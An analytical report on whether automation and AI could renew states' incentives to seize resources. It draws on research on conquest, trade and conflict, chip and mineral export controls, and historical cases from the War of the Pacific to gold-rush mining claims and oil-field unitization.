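If states fight less over territory when they rely less on land rents, AI might lead them to fight more by making them rely on those rents again. The effect would depend on the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources. In the earlier example, where machines grew a hundredfold, an elasticity of 0.5 raised the resource share from 10% to 92%, which would make every country more dependent on resources than any oil exporter is today. An elasticity of 2 cut the share to 1%, and the theory would then predict less fighting over territory than now.

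With an elasticity of 2, reliance on land falls even though resource income grows. An attacker that weighed the value of a deposit against the cost of taking it would be more tempted, while the theory of land orientation implies that it would be less interested. History gives the theory some support, since large conquests had become rare by 2000 even though oil and other minerals brought in far more money than in 1900. But nuclear weapons and new alliances also discouraged conquest during that century, so we can't credit the whole change to lower reliance on land.

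The loss of wages alone would not reverse the finding. Income from robots, chips and factories is not land rent, so a country that earned 95% of its income from machines would still count as production-oriented, even if none of its people worked.

The historical relationship also may not run in reverse. War may keep a country dependent on land by discouraging people from building factories there, so conflict would be partly a cause of land dependence. Adjusting for military threats reduces this problem but can't remove it. The land-oriented states of the past were also mostly agrarian or lived on oil. None was a technological leader with an automated army, so a prediction about such a state goes well beyond the data.

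A large rise in the resource share would probably make governments more interested in territory, but we can't predict from the historical record how many more wars would follow. A low share wouldn't necessarily make a state passive. The states in these studies that relied least on land sent their forces farther from home, and an AI-driven state that sold robots around the world could do the same to protect its markets.

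### Whether conquest pays

Scholars also debate whether modern conquerors have profited. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial society. Germany, for example, took roughly a third of France's output between 1940 and 1944. Modern countries depend on railways, factories and newspapers, which an occupier can control from a few places. Most people also keep working because they need wages to buy food.

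Strikes against an occupying army can fail. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, in January 1923, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate. The German government supported the strikers by printing money, which made the country's already severe inflation much worse, and it called off the resistance in September.

Liberman's evidence weakens the premise that human work is hard to steal. In the earlier conquest calculation, where the conqueror kept only 20% of wage income, automation turned a yearly loss of 15 into a gain of 12.5. If a ruthless conqueror could keep 50%, it would gain 3 before automation and 14 afterward. Automation would then matter much less to the decision, because conquest would be profitable without it.

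Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquering an advanced economy is much less profitable than it used to be. Multinational companies spread production over many countries, so a conqueror might capture a factory that assembles engines but not the suppliers of its parts. Foreign investors may stay away, and innovation suffers if skilled people leave or lose the freedom to work as they like. Brooks did not apply this argument to poor countries that depend on raw materials.

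Some of these reasons would disappear without human workers. Liberman's occupier uses hunger and fear to make workers cooperate, and neither affects machines. A conqueror that could install its own software would not need coercion, but if the owners had locked the machines, it could not use hunger or fear to make them work. The loss of innovation would matter less to an occupier that brought its own AI researchers. Dispersed production would still protect automated factories, because robots also need parts from abroad. This protection would weaken only if AI allowed each country to make everything at home.

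None of this explains why strong countries leave weak oil states alone, since oil is easy to extract and needs few workers. *Crude Calculations* (2021) argues that a conqueror's productivity has opposing effects on the profit from conquest. Higher productivity raises the opportunity cost, because the people and equipment sent abroad could have earned more at home, but it also lets the country build a stronger army.

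Conquest has an opportunity cost even when robots replace human workers, and fast growth could make that cost enormous. If an economy doubles its stock of robots every year, sending one robot to guard a foreign mine for three years means forgoing the seven more it would have led to at home, and the robot itself may be lost. The opportunity cost falls once land, ore or electricity limits growth at home, because extra robots there then add little. Conquest would therefore be least attractive during the fastest growth and more attractive once these limits slowed it.

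### The War of the Pacific

In 1874 Bolivia promised not to raise taxes on Chilean companies mining nitrate, a fertilizer ingredient, in its coastal desert. Four years later it imposed a new tax. A Chilean company refused to pay, Bolivia moved to auction the company's property, and Chilean troops landed on the day of the planned sale in February 1879. A secret alliance with Bolivia drew Peru into the war. Chile won, took the nitrate regions of both countries and left Bolivia without a coast.

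Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the War of the Pacific to the rising value of guano and report that victory increased Chile's treasury by 900%. By 1879, when the war began, nitrate, another fertilizer, mattered more than guano, but resources were plainly central. The war, which predates the period Meierding studied, is the best historical match for the prediction that AI-driven states would seize resources. The desert Chile seized had few inhabitants, and most of the workers in its main port were already Chilean, so Chile had no hostile workforce to control. An AI-driven conqueror that brought its own machines would be in a similar position.

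German chemists developed an industrial way to make nitrogen fertilizer from air before the First World War, and the nitrate industry on the land Chile had conquered collapsed between the world wars. By then, Chile had taxed nitrate for decades. If AI research produced substitutes faster, a conqueror would have less time to recover its costs.

### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the US froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil sales. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and invaded Southeast Asia, including the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

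Oil was a direct reason for Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies, but Meierding treats the invasion as a campaign within Japan's war against China, because Japan would not have fought for the oil without that war. Japan captured the oil fields within a few months and repaired much of the damage done by the retreating owners. But American submarines sank so many tankers that hardly any oil was reaching Japan by 1945. Shipments from an automated mine overseas would also be vulnerable to attack, however few workers the mine needed.

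### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Iraq ended its war with Iran in 1988 with large debts, which low oil prices made harder to repay. It accused Kuwait of pushing prices down by producing more than its quota, and invaded in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which shows how quickly a losing occupier can ruin the resource it seized.

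Acemoglu and colleagues attribute Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait to a dispute over the Rumaila oil field, which crosses the border. Meierding calls the invasion an "oil gambit", the only one she identifies, but gives more weight to Iraqi government records that American forces captured in 2003. These records show that Saddam Hussein believed the United States wanted to remove him and was causing Iraq's economic crisis by encouraging Kuwait to overproduce oil and refuse to cancel Iraq's debts. After a meeting with the US ambassador failed to convince him otherwise, he decided that conquering Kuwait was the only way to survive.

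These accounts can be combined, because Saddam's fear was partly about losing the oil income that kept his government in power. The timing fits Markowitz's theory better than a simple scarcity explanation, because Iraq attacked when oil was cheap and the income it depended on was shrinking. An AI-driven state that depended on mineral rents could likewise become more dangerous if a substitute made its minerals less valuable.

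### Threats and uses of force since 2022

RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) says the norm against conquest is crumbling. It calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire country, but warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps the land it has taken. Altman's data suggest that the norm was never as strong as the article implies, at least against small seizures. Ukraine has coal, lithium and rich farmland, but the presence of minerals in occupied territory doesn't show that Russia took it for them. Vladimir Putin justified the invasion mainly by citing NATO, Russian history and the protection of Russian speakers.

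Venezuela's dispute with Guyana looks more like one of Meierding's oil spats. Venezuela has claimed about two thirds of Guyana since the 19th century, and it pressed the claim harder after ExxonMobil found large amounts of oil offshore in 2015. In March 2025 a Venezuelan patrol ship approached one of the company's production vessels and then left.

The United States has recently made an unusually explicit link between force and oil. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers traveling to and from Venezuela, and demanded that the country return oil, land and other assets that he said it had stolen. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to face drug charges in New York, and Trump said US oil companies would repair the country's oil industry. However, the operation did not seize any oil fields, and the government's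 legal case was about drugs.

Motives are even harder to identify in the case of Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark with deposits of rare earths. In January 2025, Trump declined to rule out using force to acquire it, and Michael Waltz, his choice for national security adviser, told Fox News that the issue was critical minerals and natural resources. In December 2025, Trump said the US needed Greenland for national security, not minerals, and in January 2026 he said he would not use force. Such statements are poor evidence of motive, because a leader may emphasize resources to persuade voters that a policy will be profitable, or downplay them to avoid accusations of theft.

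## Whether trade has kept states at peace, and how it is used for pressure

If a state loses its trade with any country it attacks, trading partners should fight less often. Researchers have looked for this effect in the historical record for decades, but peace also encourages trade, so a link between the two doesn't show which caused which. The effect is also hard to isolate because neighbors trade more than distant countries do and have more to quarrel about.

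### Whether trading partners fight less

In studies beginning in the 1990s, John Oneal and Bruce Russett measured the trade between two countries as a share of each one's income and used the lower of the two shares. Pairs with higher figures had fewer militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war. To reduce the chance that peace caused the trade, they compared each year's disputes with the previous year's trade. This is a weak precaution because companies that expect a conflict cut back on trade before it starts. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, describe such results as correlations, not proof of causation.

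Katherine Barbieri (1996), by contrast, found that between 1870 and 1938 low to moderate trade dependence was associated with less conflict, but high dependence could be associated with more. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?* that Barbieri did not adjust for distance, so some of the extra conflict may be due to proximity, since heavy traders are often neighbors.

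Barbieri also measured dependence as a partner's share of a country's total trade, not as trade with that partner relative to the country's income. The share of income is a better guide to how much a country would lose if war cut off the trade. Suppose one country's trade equals 40% of its income, and a tenth of that trade is with its neighbor. Another country's trade equals only 5% of its income, but half of it is with the neighbor. Losing the neighbor's trade would affect 4% of income in the first country and 2.5% in the second, yet Barbieri's measure makes the second look far more dependent.

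Later studies estimated the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together. *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), by Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny, found that conflict reduces trade but that trade does not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that trade does reduce conflict once the analysis properly accounts for distance and the size of the countries. Because the result depends so much on the choice of adjustments, the effect of trade on conflict is probably modest.

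Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) puts more weight on wealth and open financial markets. Rich countries gain less from seizing land, and open markets let a government show that it is serious. If a leader keeps making threats while investors pull out their money, the rival can see that the leader is willing to accept economic losses, which reduces the uncertainty that can lead to war. In Gartzke's data from 1950 to 1992, these factors account for the peace that others had credited to democracy. Allan Dafoe showed in 2011 that this finding about democracy depends partly on leaving out some communist countries and the years before 1966. It is also hard to rule out that governments open their markets and investors arrive where both already expect peace.

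### Trade with a neighbor and trade with everyone else

A country that buys all its grain from one neighbor would go hungry in a border war with that neighbor, so it has good reason to make concessions. If it can buy from twenty other countries, the same war would do it much less harm, and it has less reason to concede. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig therefore expected trade between two countries to make war between them less likely, and their trade with everyone else to make it more likely.

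Martin and colleagues' data, from 1950 to 2000, mostly agree. For bordering countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, their simplest estimates imply that doubling imports from each other, as a share of income, lowers the odds of a militarized dispute by about 8%. Doubling imports from everyone else raises the odds by about 21%. If both double, the odds rise by about 11%. In a fuller analysis, they estimate that three decades of globalization raised the yearly risk of conflict between countries within 1,000 kilometers of each other by around 20%, or about one percentage point. For countries farther apart, the effect was very small.

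To deal with reverse causation, Martin and colleagues compared disputes with trade four years earlier and adjusted for past wars, alliances, democracy and how similarly the two countries voted at the United Nations. In a stricter test, they compared each pair only with itself over time, which removes lasting influences such as an old friendship. Trade with other countries still raised the risk of conflict, but trade between the two no longer appeared to lower it. They attribute this to poor trade records from countries in conflict, and report that both effects hold when they use instruments, meaning outside influences on trade that should not affect conflict directly. Even so, the evidence that outside trade makes neighbors readier to fight is stronger than the evidence that trade between them keeps the peace.

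An AI-driven state that made most goods at home would be like the country with twenty grain suppliers, because a war with its neighbor would cut off little that it needed.

### How trade could hold alliances together

An attacker may also have to fight its target's allies. Jackson and Nei ask whether any set of alliances could keep the peace without trade. In their model, states ally to attack or defend, and they drop any alliance they don't need for their own safety, because maintaining one takes resources.

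Jackson and Nei prove that without trade, no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable, whatever the balance of military strength. For example, if three equally strong states have no allies, any two can gain by joining forces against the third. If two are already allied, they outnumber the third. If all three are allied, two can still turn on the other.

Trade changes the result in two ways. States keep alliances that bring in trade even when they don't need them for defense, so a potential victim has more allies. An attacker also loses its trade with the victim. If two of the three states could each gain 5 by conquering the third but would each lose trade worth 8, they would not attack.

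History broadly fits this account. Before 1950, the average country had about 2.5 alliances, and about 30% of alliances ended within five years. Between 1951 and 2003, the average was 10.5, and about 5% ended within five years. For every 1,000 pairs of countries, there were 0.56 wars a year from 1820 to 1959 and 0.05 from 1960 to 2000. Exports rose from 7% of world output in 1950 to 25% in 2012.

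Part of the fall in wars per pair of states comes from the growing number of states. The world had 23 states in 1816 and 192 in 2003, and most of the added pairs are too far apart to have much reason to fight. Wars per country fell less, but still by about two thirds. Militarized disputes per pair fell by only half, which fits Martin and colleagues' argument that globalization makes large wars rarer but does less to prevent local clashes.

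Jackson and Nei acknowledge that incomes, democracy and technology changed over the same period. They doubt that nuclear weapons explain the pattern, because in their model states protected by such weapons would need no allies, while real states gained many more. That argument assumes that states drop every alliance they don't need, but real governments rarely do, and many joined alliances to be protected by another country's nuclear weapons. Trade alone is also clearly not enough to keep the peace, since exports were about 12% of world output in 1973 and had been just as high in 1913, a year before the First World War.

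### Expected trade

Dale Copeland offers an explanation for such exceptions in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that a state that depends on imports stays peaceful as long as it expects to keep getting them, but that the same dependence gives it a reason to fight if it expects its suppliers to cut it off.

Suppose a state gains 10 a year from trade with a supplier and values each year's gain at 95% of the one before. If it expects the trade to last forever, the trade is worth 200. Conquering the supplier would secure the same gains but cost 100, leaving a net value of 100, so the state prefers to trade. If it instead sees a 10% chance each year that the supplier will stop selling for good, the trade is worth only about 69, and conquest becomes the better choice, even though the two countries trade as much today as before.

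In this example, the state's choice changes once the yearly risk of a cutoff passes about 5%. If it gained only 4 a year from the trade, conquest would lose money no matter how likely a cutoff was. War therefore requires both heavy dependence and pessimism about the future. Studies that measure only current trade don't distinguish optimistic importers from pessimistic ones, which may be one reason their results conflict.

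Copeland's theory is harder to test than the others because expectations leave fewer records than shipments do. Researchers have to infer them from letters, speeches and war plans, and they can easily read pessimism into the records of any government that later went to war.

### Europe before 1914

Copeland argues that German leaders before 1914 feared that Russia's rise and the closed markets of other empires would leave German industry short of raw materials and customers. O'Rourke's *Power and Plenty in 2030* (2009) draws on the historian Avner Offer to support part of this argument. Both Britain and Germany relied on food and raw materials from overseas. British planners worried at first about their own supplies, then realized that a blockade could be a weapon against Germany. German commanders concluded that they could not sustain a long war without imports, so they planned an overwhelming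 attack on France.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Germany's foreign trade was still growing, and British governments had rejected proposals for tariffs on foreign goods. German generals worried more about Russia's army and railways, and expected that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat. That fear could have been reason enough to attack.

War with Britain was also the surest way for Germany to lose its overseas trade. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, kept the Netherlands out of the invasion plan partly so that its neutral ports could keep supplying Germany. Dependence on imports therefore shaped Germany's war plans, but there is less evidence that it explains the decision to go to war. Copeland's theory better fits Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, after the United States cut off its oil.

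Importers who lose faith in markets may also try to secure supplies by contract. In 2008, after a sharp rise in food prices, the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics planned to lease almost half of Madagascar's arable land for 99 years. A manager said that food could be a weapon and that the company could ship the harvest to Korea in a crisis. A coup soon toppled Madagascar's government, and the country's new leader canceled the deal. O'Rourke finds the company's reasoning more alarming than the deal's terms, because governments that reason the same way could end up competing for exclusive control of resources.

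### How dependence becomes pressure

A supplier can exploit a buyer's dependence without force by threatening to stop selling. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a modern form of this in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to run through a few hubs because new users prefer to join the network that others already use. A government with legal power over a hub can shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or use it to watch them, which they call the panopticon effect.

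Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks around the world. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, it disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Iran could still find buyers for its oil, but it had no good substitute for SWIFT and found it much harder to collect payment.

AI hardware depends on similar hubs. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Refining therefore gives China more leverage than mining does. The United States has a comparable position in advanced chips, because most of them rely on American designs, software or equipment, even when they are made abroad.

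A supplier gains power from a buyer's dependence mainly when ending the trade would hurt the buyer much more than the supplier. Using that power also weakens it, as China found when its 2010 limits on rare earth exports set off a search for substitutes. A supplier can therefore gain more from threatening a cutoff than from carrying it out.

### American controls on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting computing time on the same chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips as data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

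American policy has changed direction at times. In January 2026 the government eased its review of license applications to export some chips to China. The terms in the Federal Register require an independent laboratory to check every shipment and the exporter to list remote users from China and several other countries.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted the rental of chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia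 H100 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading AI companies train their models on many thousands of chips, so the rule affects large users but not most small ones.

Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the systems that online stores and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on their chip purchases.

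The rule has both of Farrell and Newman's effects. A Malaysian data center with a Chinese customer may have no American owner, but it needs American technology, so the US government can influence whom it serves. Data centers and chip exporters must also investigate who owns their customers, which could help the government see much more clearly who is using the chips.

BIS presents the rule as an extension of existing controls, and The National Law Review reports that BIS considers the rentals to have been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. If Copeland is right, this dispute matters beyond the chips it affects, because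 a buyer that believes the government may later declare today's purchase illegal will expect less from future trade than the current rules suggest.

The effects also reach friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates faces new license requirements and that Israel-based chip designers without existing approval face immediate disruption.

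### Chinese controls on minerals and AI

China has restricted mineral exports mostly in response to American measures. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. China began controlling exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, and extended the controls that October.

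Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce later that month, and China suspended the newer restrictions for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of the newer rare earth controls only until January 10, 2027, and the suspension of the December 2024 ban only until January 27. General licensing requirements and a ban on sales to the American military remain. The National reports that American officials have questioned whether China has kept its earlier promises on minerals. Importers can therefore get most of what they need, but they have no assurance that this will last beyond winter.

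China is preparing similar powers over AI. A draft of October 2026 would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the controls would cover any model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. By late October, no released Chinese model had passed the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

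Companies would need a license to transfer such a model's core technology abroad. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and some open-source exports would get automatic approval. While the draft is under review, companies already have to register any planned export of the listed technologies. This requirement also covers sales of a Chinese company to foreign owners. ChinaTalk connects this rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta before Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

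China's commerce ministry says the draft export controls are meant to ensure safety. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that some of the technologies could help attackers write malicious code and disrupt critical infrastructure. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* gives reasons to doubt that safety is the whole explanation. The list includes chip designs and methods for combining different makers' chips, which carry little risk of misuse but help Chinese companies work around American controls. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models over the internet, but unlike customers who have their own copies, they would depend on the provider to keep the models running.

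China has less leverage over AI models than over rare earths. Anyone who has already downloaded an open model can keep running it, and American companies sell strong alternatives. The draft would give China more power over future models, especially in countries that can't get or afford American ones.

### Agreements among allies

Importers can protect themselves by arranging supplies with friendly countries. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz lent $250 million to Lynas, an Australian producer, in return for long-term deliveries. In October 2025 the United States and Australia each agreed to provide at least $1 billion for mineral projects within six months. Such deals can pay for mines and refineries that private investors avoid because China could drive them out of business by cutting its prices.

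Diversifying in this way makes coercion less effective, but Martin and colleagues' results imply that it also leaves a country with less to lose in a conflict with a neighbor whose exports it can replace. This concern applies more to China and Japan than to China and the United States, because the estimated effect is very small for countries far apart. An importer might reduce the problem by building enough outside supply to survive a cutoff while still buying from its neighbor in normal times.

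Allies can also coordinate their restrictions. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) models a possible war between the United States and China. In the model, Chinese export restrictions have more effect than American ones when each country acts alone, but American restrictions become much more powerful when the whole Western coalition adopts them. Reshipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade restrictions, which helps explain the American effort to control data centers abroad.

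### Which exports are worth restricting

Chips, drones and machine tools are dual-use goods, meaning that both armies and civilians use them. Alekseev and Lin calculate how heavily a government should tax exports of such goods to a possible enemy. Apart from the usual commercial reasons for taxing trade, the best tax in their simplest model rises or falls with

(w × M − D) ÷ ε

M is the share of export sales that ends up with the foreign military, directly or inside other products. D is the share that returns to buyers at home inside imports, which the tax makes more expensive. The weight w is how much military advantage matters relative to consumption, and ε is the elasticity of demand for the good.

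In one illustration, about 20 cents of each dollar of American chips sold to China reaches the Chinese military, and about 10 cents comes back to the United States in electronics. If w is 1, the difference is 10 cents and there is a case for a tax, but the case disappears if w is below 0.5. A high elasticity also weakens the case, because China could easily use its own chips instead. Governments may ban a product when the best tax would be very high but they have no practical way to charge it.

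The same reasoning suggests that controls should focus on goods with few civilian uses, but policy has moved in the opposite direction. The European Union's list of dual-use goods has doubled over two decades, and Alekseev and Lin find that the additions after 2021 were mostly goods with less military use. They also estimate that subsidizing domestic industry is about five times as effective as restricting trade at improving a country's military position, because most military production is domestic.

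### Whether controls make war less likely

Alekseev and Lin treat the chance of war as given, so their model can show how controls affect a country's position in a war but not whether controls make war more likely. Even a small increase in that chance could outweigh the military benefit.

Suppose any war would do a country 100 units of harm, and losing it would do another 100. Without controls, there is a 10% chance of war and a 50% chance of losing it, so the expected harm is 15 (0.1 × 150). If controls cut the chance of losing to 40%, the expected harm falls to 14. But if they also raise the chance of war from 10% to 11%, the expected harm is 15.4, more than without controls. The benefit disappears once the chance of war passes about 10.7%. If controls instead deter the rival and reduce the chance of war to 9%, the expected harm falls to 12.6.

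Controls could deter a rival by slowing its development of military AI and making it less confident of victory. They could also prevent it from gaining a sudden advantage that might tempt its opponents to attack first. But the target may come to believe it is in decline and has reason to fight early. In Copeland's theory, the target will also try to replace or seize what it expects to lose.

Chips are hard to seize in working order, so chip controls give China a stronger reason to build its own factories than to capture Taiwan's. But the controls may also weaken one of China's reasons not to invade. If Chinese companies could freely buy the best chips made in Taiwan, an invasion that stopped production there would hurt them badly, and the less they can buy, the less they would lose. Ore is easier to capture than chips, so mineral controls are more likely to provoke an attack when a small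 country cuts off a powerful neighbor.

So far, the United States and China have responded to each other's controls with more controls and then a truce, and neither has used force. This is some evidence that two suppliers that need each other's goods will bargain, although nuclear weapons gave both governments another strong reason for caution. Researchers have not measured how the controls have affected the risk of war, and wars are too rare for four years to reveal a change.

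The way a government imposes controls could matter as much as their strength. A narrow restriction with clear conditions for lifting it leaves the target confident about the rest of its trade, while a broad one that officials can extend at short notice or reinterpret after the fact gives it reason to expect more cutoffs. Repeated two-month extensions have the same drawback, because a new mine or refinery takes years to build and an importer has to decide now whether it will need one.

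## How firms have competed for resources with and without law

A government can restrict chip exports because chipmakers have to obey its laws, which also stop them from seizing each other's goods. Firms have sometimes operated without such an authority, and how they behaved then helps show how much of their present restraint comes from law and how much comes from trade being more profitable than force.

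### Trading companies with armies

In the 17th century the Dutch and English authorities gave some companies a monopoly on trade with distant regions and the right to wage war there. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes these companies as part business and part state. They had private shareholders who expected a profit, but they could also collect taxes, sign treaties and put criminals on trial. The Dutch East India Company had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas.

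Companies used force partly to cut costs. Unarmed merchants had to pay others for protection or risk robbery, while a company with its own warships could protect its cargo more cheaply. It could also use those ships to attack competitors, as the Dutch company did when it took Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands from the Portuguese. In 1621 the Dutch company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. They were an unusually tempting target because there were only a handful of them, they were weakly defended, and holding them gave the company a worldwide monopoly. It killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants and brought in enslaved workers to tend the trees.

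The companies negotiated where force was less promising. The English East India Company could not challenge the Mughal emperor, who ruled 100 million people and had hundreds of thousands of cavalry, so it made deals with him. The company still wanted profit when the empire declined in the 18th century, but its opponents were now weaker, so it relied more on its armies and conquered a territory much larger than Britain.

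In North America, the Hudson's Bay Company also had the right to raise an army, yet it bought almost all its furs from indigenous suppliers, whose skills it needed. An AI-driven firm that could do its suppliers' work with its own machines would lose that reason not to use force.

Conquest could also ruin a company. The Dutch West India Company captured half of Brazil, then lost it, and spent more than all its profits on the contest. For most of the 18th century, the Dutch East India Company's territories cost more to run than its trade brought in, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Phillips and Sharman blame growing military costs and the expense of governing large populations. A firm that wanted only a mine, and ran it with robots, could avoid much of the expense of governing but would still face the military costs.

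### Miners with guns

The California gold rush began in 1848 with no mining law, because the American military governor had abolished the Mexican rules without replacing them. Soldiers who earned $7 a month were deserting to dig for gold. By the end of the year, up to 10,000 people were mining land that none of them owned. Nearly all of them carried guns, but Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, finds few reports of violence.

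At first there was plenty of land in the California gold rush. The known gold fields grew to more than 10,000 square miles within six months, so if a good spot was taken, it was easier for a miner to move on than to fight for it. Tens of thousands of people arrived in 1849, and the best ground filled up. Miners then began holding meetings to divide it into claims, which were plots of limited size that the other miners would help the holder defend.

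Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, all of which miners had settled by majority vote. On one crowded stretch of river, newcomers outvoted the first arrivals and cut each claim to 40 feet. Umbeck points out that if miners are about equally skilled with guns, the majority would also win a fight. The vote therefore produced roughly the same result as a battle would have, but without deaths.

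Limiting access could also prevent waste. Suppose a river bar yields $15 a day per miner with 50 miners, but only $10 with 100, because the first 50 would have found half of the extra miners' gold anyway. If everyone could earn $10 a day elsewhere, 50 miners together earn $250 a day more at the bar than they would elsewhere. With 100 miners, nobody earns any more. In Umbeck's theory, people agree on property rights when the gain from keeping others out exceeds the cost of negotiating and enforcing the agreement.

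Karen Clay and Gavin Wright describe a less orderly system in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012). Of the 52 early mining codes they examined, all limited the size of claims and 42 required holders to keep working their claims. Anyone could take over a neglected claim, and this "claim jumping" was the most common way to acquire a claim. Their earlier paper, *Order Without Law*, describes the result as chronic insecurity and litigation. But this insecurity didn't have to lead to bloodshed, since McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, finds that both claim holders and claim jumpers followed strict rules.

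California as a whole was not peaceful. According to Roth's *Table and Figures from “Criminologists and Historians of Crime”*, adults in eight of its counties had at least a 1 in 72 chance of being murdered between 1850 and 1865, or roughly 87 murders a year per 100,000 adults. These figures cover whole counties, not mining camps. *The Gold Rush and Afterwards* attributes San Francisco's high murder rate mainly to disputes between unrelated people, including some over land and mining claims.

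The miners' restraint also did not extend to everyone. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 California Indians from 1846 to 1873, Newsweek reports. The Native American Heritage Commission's *Timeline of Genocide Incidents in the Southern Goldfields Region* counts more than 200 of these deaths in one mining region. Foreign miners had to pay a special tax that began at $20 a month.

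Force was a poor choice for two miners in a dispute because they were about equally strong, the prize was one small plot of uncertain value, and the winner would still have to dig. The trading companies often faced much weaker opponents and fought for prizes that no single miner could hold. An AI-driven mining firm would be more like the companies, because it could work a thousand claims at once.

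Roughly equal parties can still fight if they follow different rules. In 1892 large ranchers in Wyoming hired gunmen to attack people they accused of stealing cattle, and the fighting ended only when the US Army stepped in. *High Noon On the Western Range* argues that this conflict, the Johnson County War, was a clash between two systems of property rights. The big ranchers depended on open grazing land, which the settlers were fencing off. Popular accounts instead describe the war as big companies against small settlers.

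### Oil companies that could not agree on shares

American oil companies in the 1920s had courts to protect them, but the law encouraged waste. Under the rule of capture, oil belonged to whoever pumped it up, even if it had flowed from under a neighbor's land. Several companies usually leased land above the same reservoir, and if one waited, its neighbors would drain the oil. Each company therefore drilled as fast as it could, which released the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface and left much of the oil trapped underground.

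*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites a federal estimate that competitive drilling recovered only 20–25% of the oil, when controlled pumping could have recovered 85–90%. At the Hendrick field in Texas, companies drilled eight wells on every 80 acres when one would have been enough, and each well cost $57,000. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports that needless wells in the East Texas field alone had cost over $200 million by 1937.

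The most complete remedy is unitization, in which one company runs the whole field and the others receive a share of the net revenue. By 1947, companies had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American fields. Libecap and Wiggins blame private information, which can also prevent states from reaching a settlement. Each company knew more about its own lease than its neighbors did, and engineers could interpret the same rock differently. At the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60–100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years.

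The shares also had to be permanent, because once a single operator had rearranged the wells, nobody could tell whose land the oil came from. Permanent shares gave small companies a reason to hold out. Suppose a field is worth 100 if the companies unitize it now and 90 if they wait a year. A company that could have 5% now, but expects new production data to raise its share to 6%, gets 5 by joining and 5.4 by waiting, so it waits and the others lose 10.4. A company with most of the field would bear most of the loss, so it would have much less reason to delay.

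Three sets of rules produced very different results.

| Where | Rule for unitizing a field | Share of 1975 output from fully unitized fields |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Companies can agree before drilling | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After drilling, 63% of the operators, weighted by acreage, can force the rest to join | 38% |
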